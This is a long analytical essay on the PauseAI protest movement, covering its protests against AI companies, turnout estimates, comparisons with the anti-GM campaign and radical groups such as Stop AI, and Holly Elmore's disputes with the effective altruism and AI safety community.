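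There is no record of a PauseAI protest at Anthropic in 2023 or 2024. The dated list, which ends in February 2024, includes none, and neither do PauseAI's milestones for later years, though these are selective and could omit a small local protest. Elmore spoke at a rally that began outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, but Stop the AI Race organised it. According to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the rally drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

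### The OpenAI protest of February 2024

Elmore began planning a general protest against OpenAI about six weeks in advance. Then news broke that OpenAI had revised its usage policy and taken a contract with the Pentagon. Elmore kept a pause as the "big ask" but added a "small ask", that OpenAI reverse the change, because journalists need a topical reason to cover a protest.

While drafting the press release, Elmore quoted OpenAI's charter, its guiding statement of principles, and then started writing "charter" where she meant the usage policy. Her proofreaders missed the mistake. The publicity therefore suggested that OpenAI had broken its most basic commitments, when it had changed less fundamental rules. Other materials copied the wording, and she repeated the mistake aloud in several places.

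When Elmore noticed the error, she spent hours tracking down everywhere it had appeared. She replaced the word, noted that earlier versions had been wrong, and told the protesters' group chat. She couldn't reach everyone, because some people had only seen a flyer or a public listing. The protest went ahead, and she considered it a success.

That evening Mikhail Samin, who had attended, sent Elmore a document he intended to publish. By her account, he accused her in it of something like a bait and switch. Samin thought she should have changed the event more radically or cancelled it, and he wanted the EA community to have ways of preventing such "unilateral action". The next day, Elmore publicly admitted the error, denied any intention to mislead, and said that PauseAI US would not answer to EA.

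Elmore is summarising a charge against herself, so she may not represent Samin's view fairly. But deliberate deception seems unlikely, since she corrected the error before the protest and labelled the corrections. Samin's case is stronger for people who never saw the correction, some of whom may have come to protest against a breach of the charter that hadn't happened. Cancelling the protest would have been excessive, because OpenAI had changed its policy and Elmore had planned the protest before the military story appeared. The episode also supports her argument for short slogans, because the error was in the topical demand, which needed explaining, and not in "Pause AI".

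### DeepMind and the letter

PauseAI held its next notable protest, which it called its biggest yet, outside DeepMind's London office in June 2025. It accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. PauseAI had brought about 60 volunteers to London that month for its first training conference, which probably increased turnout.

In August PauseAI UK followed up with an open letter to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, signed by about 60 British politicians. TIME covered the letter and established that DeepMind had not let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examine Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro.

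PauseAI UK suggests that the letter contributed to this. It may have, because DeepMind had been publicly embarrassed and could fix the problem with little effort. But the order of events is the only evidence. The institute may have pressed for access privately, or DeepMind may have planned to provide it anyway. A statement from either of them about why the practice changed would be much stronger evidence than the dates.

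Even so, this is the change in company behaviour that PauseAI is most likely to have helped bring about. The demand was narrow and DeepMind had already made a public commitment, so the politicians could sign without endorsing a pause. Several of them later spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025. PauseAI UK had proposed the debate and drafted some of the speeches. The protest may have helped to recruit and motivate the people who did this work, but the signatures probably put more pressure on DeepMind than the protest itself did.

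### Bigger crowds in London

In February 2026 PauseAI marched from OpenAI's London offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. Da Rui and Fournes put the turnout at 300 and call the march the largest AI safety protest to that date. PauseAI has also put the turnout at about 500. The march was co-organised by Pull the Plug, a group that focuses on the harms AI is already causing. PauseAI UK says the two groups turned out in equal numbers, so perhaps 150 of the 300 came for PauseAI.

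The speakers were just as mixed. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a speech that hardly touched on AI, given by Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store pricing. Da Rui and Fournes report that at an assembly after the march, people who had come because of present harms arrived at the demand for a pause on their own. That would be encouraging for PauseAI if it holds more widely, but people who have just marched with it are not a neutral sample.

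In September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, and supporters demonstrated outside Downing Street. On 21 November PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, put the crowd at nearly 1,000, most of them young. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives about the same number. Neither report states who counted the crowd, so the figure could be the organisers' estimate.

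PauseAI UK wrote in spring 2026 that attendance at its protests had doubled roughly every seven months. Anyone can check this against the two London marches:

doubling time = months between protests × ln 2 ÷ ln(later turnout ÷ earlier turnout)

The marches were about nine months apart. If attendance grew from 300 to 1,000, it doubled every 5.2 months, and if it grew from 500 to 1,000, it doubled every nine. Seven months is a fair middle estimate, but it depends on a handful of protests and uncertain counts. One of PauseAI UK's hopeful scenarios ends with a million people marching in Westminster. Reaching that from 1,000 takes about ten doublings, or nearly six years at one doubling every seven months. PauseAI UK's supporters generally don't think they have six years, so the scenario also includes an AI catastrophe that brings people onto the streets.

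The September surge in support partly bears this out, since Miller attributes it to the news. But most of the new supporters did not join the November march. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about one in twenty did. Politicians probably know that signing up takes only a minute.

The British government's public statements have shifted somewhat. On the day of the September protest, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, said the government needed to "heed the warnings" from those developing AI. She was responding to the same news as the protesters, so her remark is poor evidence that they persuaded her. By mid-October, Britain still had no law specifically regulating AI.

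Groups other than PauseAI have also protested about AI. On 5 December, Pull the Plug marched the same route with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Mills reports that hundreds of people came. They wanted state controls on AI and on the growth of data centres. If such groups keep growing, politicians will hear from many voters who are angry about AI, but may have trouble telling how many of them want a treaty.

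### What other movements suggest

PauseAI's most hopeful precedent is the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to these crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several countries banned crops that the European Union had approved, supermarkets removed GM products, and from 1999 the EU in effect stopped approving new GM crops. Small stunts, such as occupying the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto in superhero costumes, got a lot of attention. One researcher who compared the two movements in 2023 found no GM protests in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people.

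The same researcher, who had taken part in AI protests, nonetheless thought that a pause would be hard to win in the short run. The GM campaigners had allies in government, including Green parties, and each country could set its own rules. They could also threaten supermarkets with the loss of customers, whereas a boycott would have hurt AI developers less because they were then losing money in the hope of much larger gains later. The GM campaigners were also lucky that mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had made the public suspicious of food and genetics at the right moment.

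A bigger problem with the precedent is that its success was regional. By 2018 European farmers grew less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops a year, while American farmers grew more than 70 million. That was a victory for Europeans who didn't want to eat GM food, but a regional ban that left American AI developers free to continue would be a failure for PauseAI, because a dangerous AI system wouldn't stay in the country that built it.

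Some activists think PauseAI's protests are too polite. Michaël Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside DeepMind for a week in 2025, argued in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a one-day protest doesn't put pressure on a company. He said protesters should come back every day and be "actually annoying". Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer how Insulate Britain blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactic, but it drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Rogers also warned that violence by a few people can discredit a whole movement.

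Others find even the lawful protests off-putting. A critic in the online discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* objected to chants that called companies bad and their chief executives reckless, calling them "juvenile" and unlikely to build good relations. The comparison with GM crops recommends the opposite approach, in which AI protesters name the companies responsible instead of blaming an impersonal race. Which advice is better depends on the audience. Chants about Hassabis may well alienate researchers at DeepMind, but their support matters less to PauseAI than that of voters.

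### Lawbreaking, Stop AI and the attack on Altman's home

PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, even peacefully. Da Rui and Fournes treat nonviolence as a fixed principle and promise to dissociate publicly from anyone who advocates violence. The ban on lawbreaking also rules out sit-ins and blockades, which the civil rights movement and the suffragettes used effectively. The ban loses PauseAI some attention but makes the group easier for ordinary voters and politicians to support.

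Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and agreed on the need for direct action, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). They founded Stop AI in 2024. Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, "I kicked them out". Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* calls Stop AI the most radical of these groups. Stop AI has always described itself as nonviolent, but in November 2025 OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader in a dispute over abandoning nonviolence, and he was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025.

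On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break in. He had joined PauseAI's public Discord server, an online chat forum, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that "it's time to actually act". PauseAI condemned the attack and said that he had never been a member and that none of his messages explicitly called for violence. No court had tried the allegations when Goldman reported on the case five days after the attack, and it is unclear how the case has progressed since.

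Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long followed both groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody mentions violence. The worry is reasonable, because someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone could come to think that attacking them is justified. But Transformer points out that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to a wave of attacks on oil executives. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's current leaders, thinks that organised protest gives frightened people "something other than violence to do".

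Both effects could be real, and one case can't show which is larger. PauseAI had little control over Moreno-Gama, because its rules apply to members and volunteers, and Elmore says he never became either. Closer moderation might have flagged his December message, although someone recruiting for a march could have written the same words.

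## Holly Elmore's criticism of the AI safety community

Holly Elmore spent a decade in effective altruism (EA) before she broke with it. She organised for the movement at Harvard, where she earned a PhD in evolutionary biology, and then worked at Rethink Priorities, whose main client was Open Philanthropy, EA's largest funder. Her cause was animal welfare, but she knew the arguments about AI. In the mid-2026 podcast interview *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she told Shapira that she had once asked why nobody took those arguments to the public. She said people replied that the subject sounded too weird and would make the community look bad, so it was better to solve the problem themselves.

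ChatGPT convinced Elmore that the danger from AI was close, and after seeing polls from spring 2023, she believed the public would listen. Hardly anyone she knew wanted to try appealing to the public, so she left her job to campaign for a pause.

### From member to opponent

Elmore's September 2023 essay on the EA Forum argued that the AI safety community relied on the inside game (working within institutions) and neglected the outside game (putting public pressure on them). She thought this was an accident of history, because quiet persuasion was the only approach that could work while most people dismissed AI risk as science fiction.

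Her model was the animal welfare movement. The Good Food Institute welcomes investments by the meat producer Tyson Foods in alternatives to slaughter, while the Humane League campaigns against the same company and more radical groups break into farms to film the animals. Such pressure gives a company a reason to make a deal with the moderates, but AI companies faced nothing similar.

The essay also warned of capture, in which the people who are supposed to check an industry come to share its point of view. Many safety researchers were paid by an AI company or needed its permission to study its models. Elmore's example was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities and had to worry about losing access to them. She predicted that the community would keep helping the companies but gain little influence in return, because the companies didn't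 need the community.

At that stage, Elmore was still a member telling other members what they had missed. The dispute over the OpenAI protest in February 2024 strained that relationship, and by mid-May 2025 she had posted a farewell, declaring in its title that "influence from within" on AI doesn't work. She called herself a hypocrite for telling people they couldn't change AI companies from inside while she tried to change EA from inside. She said she would no longer be friends with anyone who worked for an AI lab, though they could still contact her to leak information or get help leaving. One reader thought the post was aimed mainly at people who put the chance of catastrophe above 10% and still worked for the companies, or stayed friendly with people who did.

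Elmore had promised not to post from that account again, but by 15 June she was arguing on the forum in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (Elmore, 2025). She now said that the community lacked courage and its members feared losing legitimacy if they opposed the companies. Around the end of 2025, she announced she no longer considered herself part of EA. She expected the movement to split into a wing that supported the industry and a wing that campaigned against it, and she thought popular support for a pause would change more minds than her arguments could.

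### Whether jobs and status bias people's judgement

Elmore compares the community to a bank regulator who has an office in the bank and whose friends all work there. He may still stop the worst abuses, but he starts to think of the bank's employees as his colleagues.

One of her examples is Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each new model in detail and puts the chance of catastrophe at about 70%. She says she asked him when he would write about Anthropic dropping the second version of its safety policy, and he answered that he would when the company had a minute to breathe. Shapira defended Mowshowitz as an analyst who tells a large audience that AI could kill them. If Elmore's account is accurate, it shows that Mowshowitz has some sympathy for Anthropic, but one postponed article is little evidence that he has been wrong about anything.

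A former OpenAI employee gave her better support in the comments on her "courage" post, writing that the companies had made it cool to race ahead and that peer pressure, money and status strongly affect even people who think they are immune. This is one person's testimony, but that person had felt the pressure.

Bias gives outsiders a reason to discount insiders' conclusions, but it doesn't show that those conclusions are false. Elmore has incentives too, since she raises the money for an organisation that depends on people believing in a pause. A fair test, which Elmore doesn't offer, would follow people with similar views on AI risk and see whether those who joined AI companies changed their minds more than those who didn't.

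She also describes the community as more uniform than it is. A reader replied to her farewell with the results of a survey of EA Forum users:

| Preferred policy | Share |
|---|---|
| Never build artificial general intelligence | 13% |
| Pause now in some form | 26% |
| Pause if a particular event or threshold occurs | 21% |
| Some other regulation | 31% |
| Neutral | 5% |
| Accelerate in a safe American lab | 5% |

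About 60% therefore favoured a ban or some kind of pause. Another reader, who had given PauseAI $30,000 partly because of Elmore's earlier posts, thought she was unwise to write off people like them.

Votes on the forum also suggest that Elmore's criticism had some support. One commenter listed high scores for several of her posts on AI, and scores of +51 and +39 for her comments criticising EA's closeness to the AI companies. A post that accused many readers of selling out had a net score of only +3 from 60 votes. Some votes count for more than others, so the exact split is unknown, but many people must have voted for it.

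Elmore answered that the forum's younger and less involved readers like the idea of a pause, as most of the public does, and that she was criticizing the core community in the San Francisco Bay Area. That claim is more defensible, since forum votes are weak evidence of what funders and employers think. But she often addresses the whole readership as "you", and several people who partly agreed with her complained that she was accusing them of things they had never done.

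### The allegation against Open Philanthropy

Elmore says she approached Open Philanthropy in 2023 the way people in EA usually propose a new cause. The funder had paid for brief investigations of many unusual causes, so she expected it to at least look into a pause, but it declined. She alleges that its staff gave her reasons they knew were untrue, and that they did so because the organisation serves Anthropic's interests. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, doesn't appear to have responded publicly.

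Elmore inferred the motive later from several connections. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's first chief executive, now works at Anthropic, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety trained people who mostly went on to work in the industry. Elmore also says that Open Philanthropy staff privately called Anthropic "our player", but she doesn't say who told her.

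Elmore told Shapira that Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $500 million or $700 million to start Anthropic. That figure is almost certainly wrong, because Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million from all investors combined.

The family and career ties are real, and they would be a good reason for Open Philanthropy to let someone else judge a proposal that threatened Anthropic, but they don't show that anyone lied. To show that, Elmore would need to say what reasons she was given and show that the staff didn't believe them. In her public accounts, she calls the reasons nonsensical but doesn't say what they were. A commenter pointed out that a funder may refuse a proposal it strongly opposes, one that narrowly misses its bar for funding, or anything in between.

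### Whether safety staff can change a company

Elmore's best evidence is the history of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, a set of commitments about what the company would do if its models became dangerous. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, helped write the first version and argued in 2023 that such commitments were better than campaigning for a pause. By her account, Anthropic has since dropped two sets of commitments, saying each time that it now knew better, and Hubinger still works there.

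This supports her view that insiders can't hold a company to its word. It also shows that they had enough influence to get the commitments written, and the policy may have changed what Anthropic did while it was in force. Judging the overall effect would require knowing how Anthropic would have behaved without these people. Elmore is suspicious of that question, which she calls "the Anthropic defense", because people who want to join can always imagine a worse company without them. She's right that such claims are easy to make and hard to check, but so is her claim that their presence achieves nothing.

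In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. They dispute this and say the company put its own interests before safety. Korbak said the complaint was about how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that grew out of ARC, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denies that it dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out.

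If Korbak is right, the case fits the 2023 essay closely, because a company punished staff over their dealings with an independent evaluator. If OpenAI is right, it shows only that the company enforces its confidentiality rules. Either way, safety researchers keep their access only as long as their employer allows it. The case doesn't show what the three had changed before they left.

There is also some evidence that staff can influence a company's decisions when enough of them want the same thing. Elmore told Shapira that some of Anthropic's decisions seem to come from a need to keep its employees happy, and she suspected that more of them were asking why the company opposed a pause. The AI employees' appeal for a way to slow development followed within weeks, and Anthropic's training delay came in November. Dario Amodei didn't attribute the delay to staff pressure, so the connection is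 a guess. But if Elmore is right about the need to keep employees happy, the claim that influence from within doesn't work is too strong.

Shapira suggested deliberately using this leverage. People Anthropic wants to hire could refuse to join unless it let them say publicly that somebody should stop the company. If enough of them made the same demand, they would be acting rather like a union. Elmore said she wished people would do something like this.

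### Reputation and rigour

Elmore also thinks respected safety researchers make a company look responsible just by working there. Most people don't expect someone who fears a technology to help build it, so they may conclude that the danger is small or that the researcher is insincere. She says a well-liked recruit also reassures colleagues who have doubts about their own jobs.

Elmore's claim that safety teams earn AI companies public trust is plausible, and companies do advertise their safety work. But she has no measurement of how much trust the teams earn, and employing safety researchers can also reduce trust in a company. Researchers who resign in protest get attention partly because they worked at the company, and warnings from company employees have helped PauseAI make its case.

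Elmore criticises EA's approach to rigour, saying that it uses demanding questions to avoid deciding whether to support a pause. In 2024 she spent a long time answering such questions for the forum's donation election, in which users vote on how to divide a fund. PauseAI US ranked well but narrowly missed receiving a share of the fund, although some readers then donated separately. She also says that people in EA stayed away from her protests and afterwards cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss the idea.

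Elmore's point about turnout is good, since the critics had helped produce the evidence they were citing. Her general charge is harder to accept. One commenter asked her what the campaign had achieved and what it had cost, which EA donors ask of every charity. Her charge would have support if funders accepted vague benefits from research inside companies while demanding figures from campaigners. She may well be right that this happens, but she hasn't documented it. When a reader said she seemed unwilling to be convinced herself, she agreed. If she takes every hard question as a sign of bad motives, her critics can't show that they asked one honestly.

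### How people could disagree in good faith

A commenter on Elmore's farewell to EA thought the dispute came down to uncertain estimates of how well a pause movement would work, how much safety work people can do inside companies, and how likely catastrophe is. In a separate discussion, a critic of PauseAI argued that much safety work reduces the risk whether or not AI slows down, so most people doing it shouldn't switch to campaigning.

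Much depends on the estimates, as simple arithmetic shows. Let *s* be the chance of a slowdown, *a* the chance of catastrophe with a slowdown, and *b* the chance of catastrophe without one.

total risk = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

A campaign that raises *s* by one percentage point cuts the total risk by 0.01 × (*b* − *a*). That is 0.4 percentage points for someone who thinks a slowdown would reduce the risk from 50% to 10%, but only 0.05 points, an eighth as much, for someone who thinks it would reduce the risk from 10% to 5%. If technical work lowered the risk by 0.1 points in both cases, the first person would favor the campaign and the second would favor the technical work, so they could disagree without either being corrupt.

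In the discussion of *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), an account of a PauseAI US conference in Washington, one participant offered only cautious support for technical research, arguing that alignment was too far behind to catch up even with much more money. Others think technical work is useless or harmful. Another participant estimated the chance of catastrophe without a slowdown at 95–97%, because they thought nobody could align modern neural networks at all. Some people believe safety research speeds up AI more than it protects anyone. Elmore herself thinks useful technical work will come after a pause, under outside regulators.

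Elmore told the commenter that the disagreement was not only about estimates, because people in EA take it for granted that safety work requires good relations with the companies. Her argument has some merit, since a researcher whose career depends on technical work has a reason to overestimate its value, and that bias will affect the result of the calculation. But the same calculation explains why people with no connection to any company also turn her down. One commenter who had never taken money from Open Philanthropy thought AI was very unlikely to end the world and said Elmore hadn't convinced them.

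### Naming individuals

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written about AI risk at Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic. He explained at length that he thought companies like Anthropic might well destroy humanity's future. Elmore replied with one word, "Sellout". The journalist Mordechai Rorvig, who interviewed her for *The moral critic of the AI industry*, had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith, but wrote that her reply made him wonder whether he had been too forgiving. When Elmore shared the interview in a post titled *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”*, a reader who also thought the move was probably a mistake asked whether she had explained her reasons anywhere.

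Elmore gave Shapira her criticisms of Carlsmith the following summer. He had listed the arguments against taking the job and then taken it, and she didn't think that describing a wrong in detail excused it. She also guessed that the job was too exciting for him to refuse. The first criticism is fair comment, because anyone can read his post and judge his reasons, but the second is about his motives, which she can't know.

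Elmore defends both kinds of criticism. She argues that a polite question only gets a prepared answer, while a blunt one might make a person look at their motives. She also says that the industry depends on the benefit of the doubt, and that by the time there is proof it may be too late. Shapira, a member of PauseAI US, agreed that she makes moral points nobody else dares to make, and that hearing her go further makes it easier for others to speak. But he thought she shouldn't present guesses about people's motives in public, because some of them would be wrong and they distract listeners from her better arguments.

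The case against Elmore is clearest in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a long online discussion from September 2026. Dave Kasten, who works on AI safety, described a pattern of harassment and speculation about his motives, including a comparison with the defence of slavery after he attended a conference that many others in the field also attended. Someone defending Elmore said they had both taken one of Kasten's jokes at face value. That might excuse her first reply, but not the comparison. Another participant had hesitated to join PauseAI UK, assuming that the whole movement approved of Elmore's methods.

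Elmore's tone draws some people to her. A commenter on the forum thought it appealed to those tired of EA's professional culture, and others cited research on radical flanks, which suggests that an extreme group can make moderates more acceptable. A sceptic replied that harsh moral condemnation hadn't worked very well in animal advocacy, the field Elmore took as her model. Nobody in the discussion could say how many supporters her approach had gained or lost.

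In *Holly's basilisk*, Elmore also raises the possibility of trials. She imagines a disaster that persuades the world to pause, and asks what would happen to the people responsible. Because she compared this to the Nuremberg trials, some readers thought she was calling for people to be punished under laws that didn't exist when they acted. Others answered that societies use trials to avoid violence, and that existing laws against reckless endangerment might apply. Elmore told Shapira that she wasn't proposing a particular law, that developers might avoid prison by cooperating, and that she mainly wanted employees to think about leaving.

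The threat could have the opposite effect. Safety researchers inside companies can give campaigners evidence to show politicians, but they are less likely to help a movement that might later want to prosecute them. The threat is also hard to reconcile with the offer of help in her farewell post.

PauseAI Global had already rejected her approach on principle. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, published after the attacks on Sam Altman's home, calls personal attacks unethical, whether or not they work. By the start of September 2026, PauseAI Global had publicly withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership, saying that attacking people's character conflicts with its commitment to nonviolence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, wrote that in PauseAI Global's position he would be frantic to cut ties too, though he didn't endorse all its reasoning.

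Several people who disliked Elmore's conduct still thought the stated rule was a mistake. Criticising someone's character isn't violence, and a movement that can never call a person untrustworthy will struggle to explain why the public shouldn't rely on a company's promises. One participant suggested that organisations should criticise only what people have done, such as breaking a commitment, and leave judgements of character to individuals. This seems sensible, and it would have allowed most of what Elmore said about Carlsmith's decision. But she could not easily use it as a defence, because she has said her personal criticisms represent her organisation's views.
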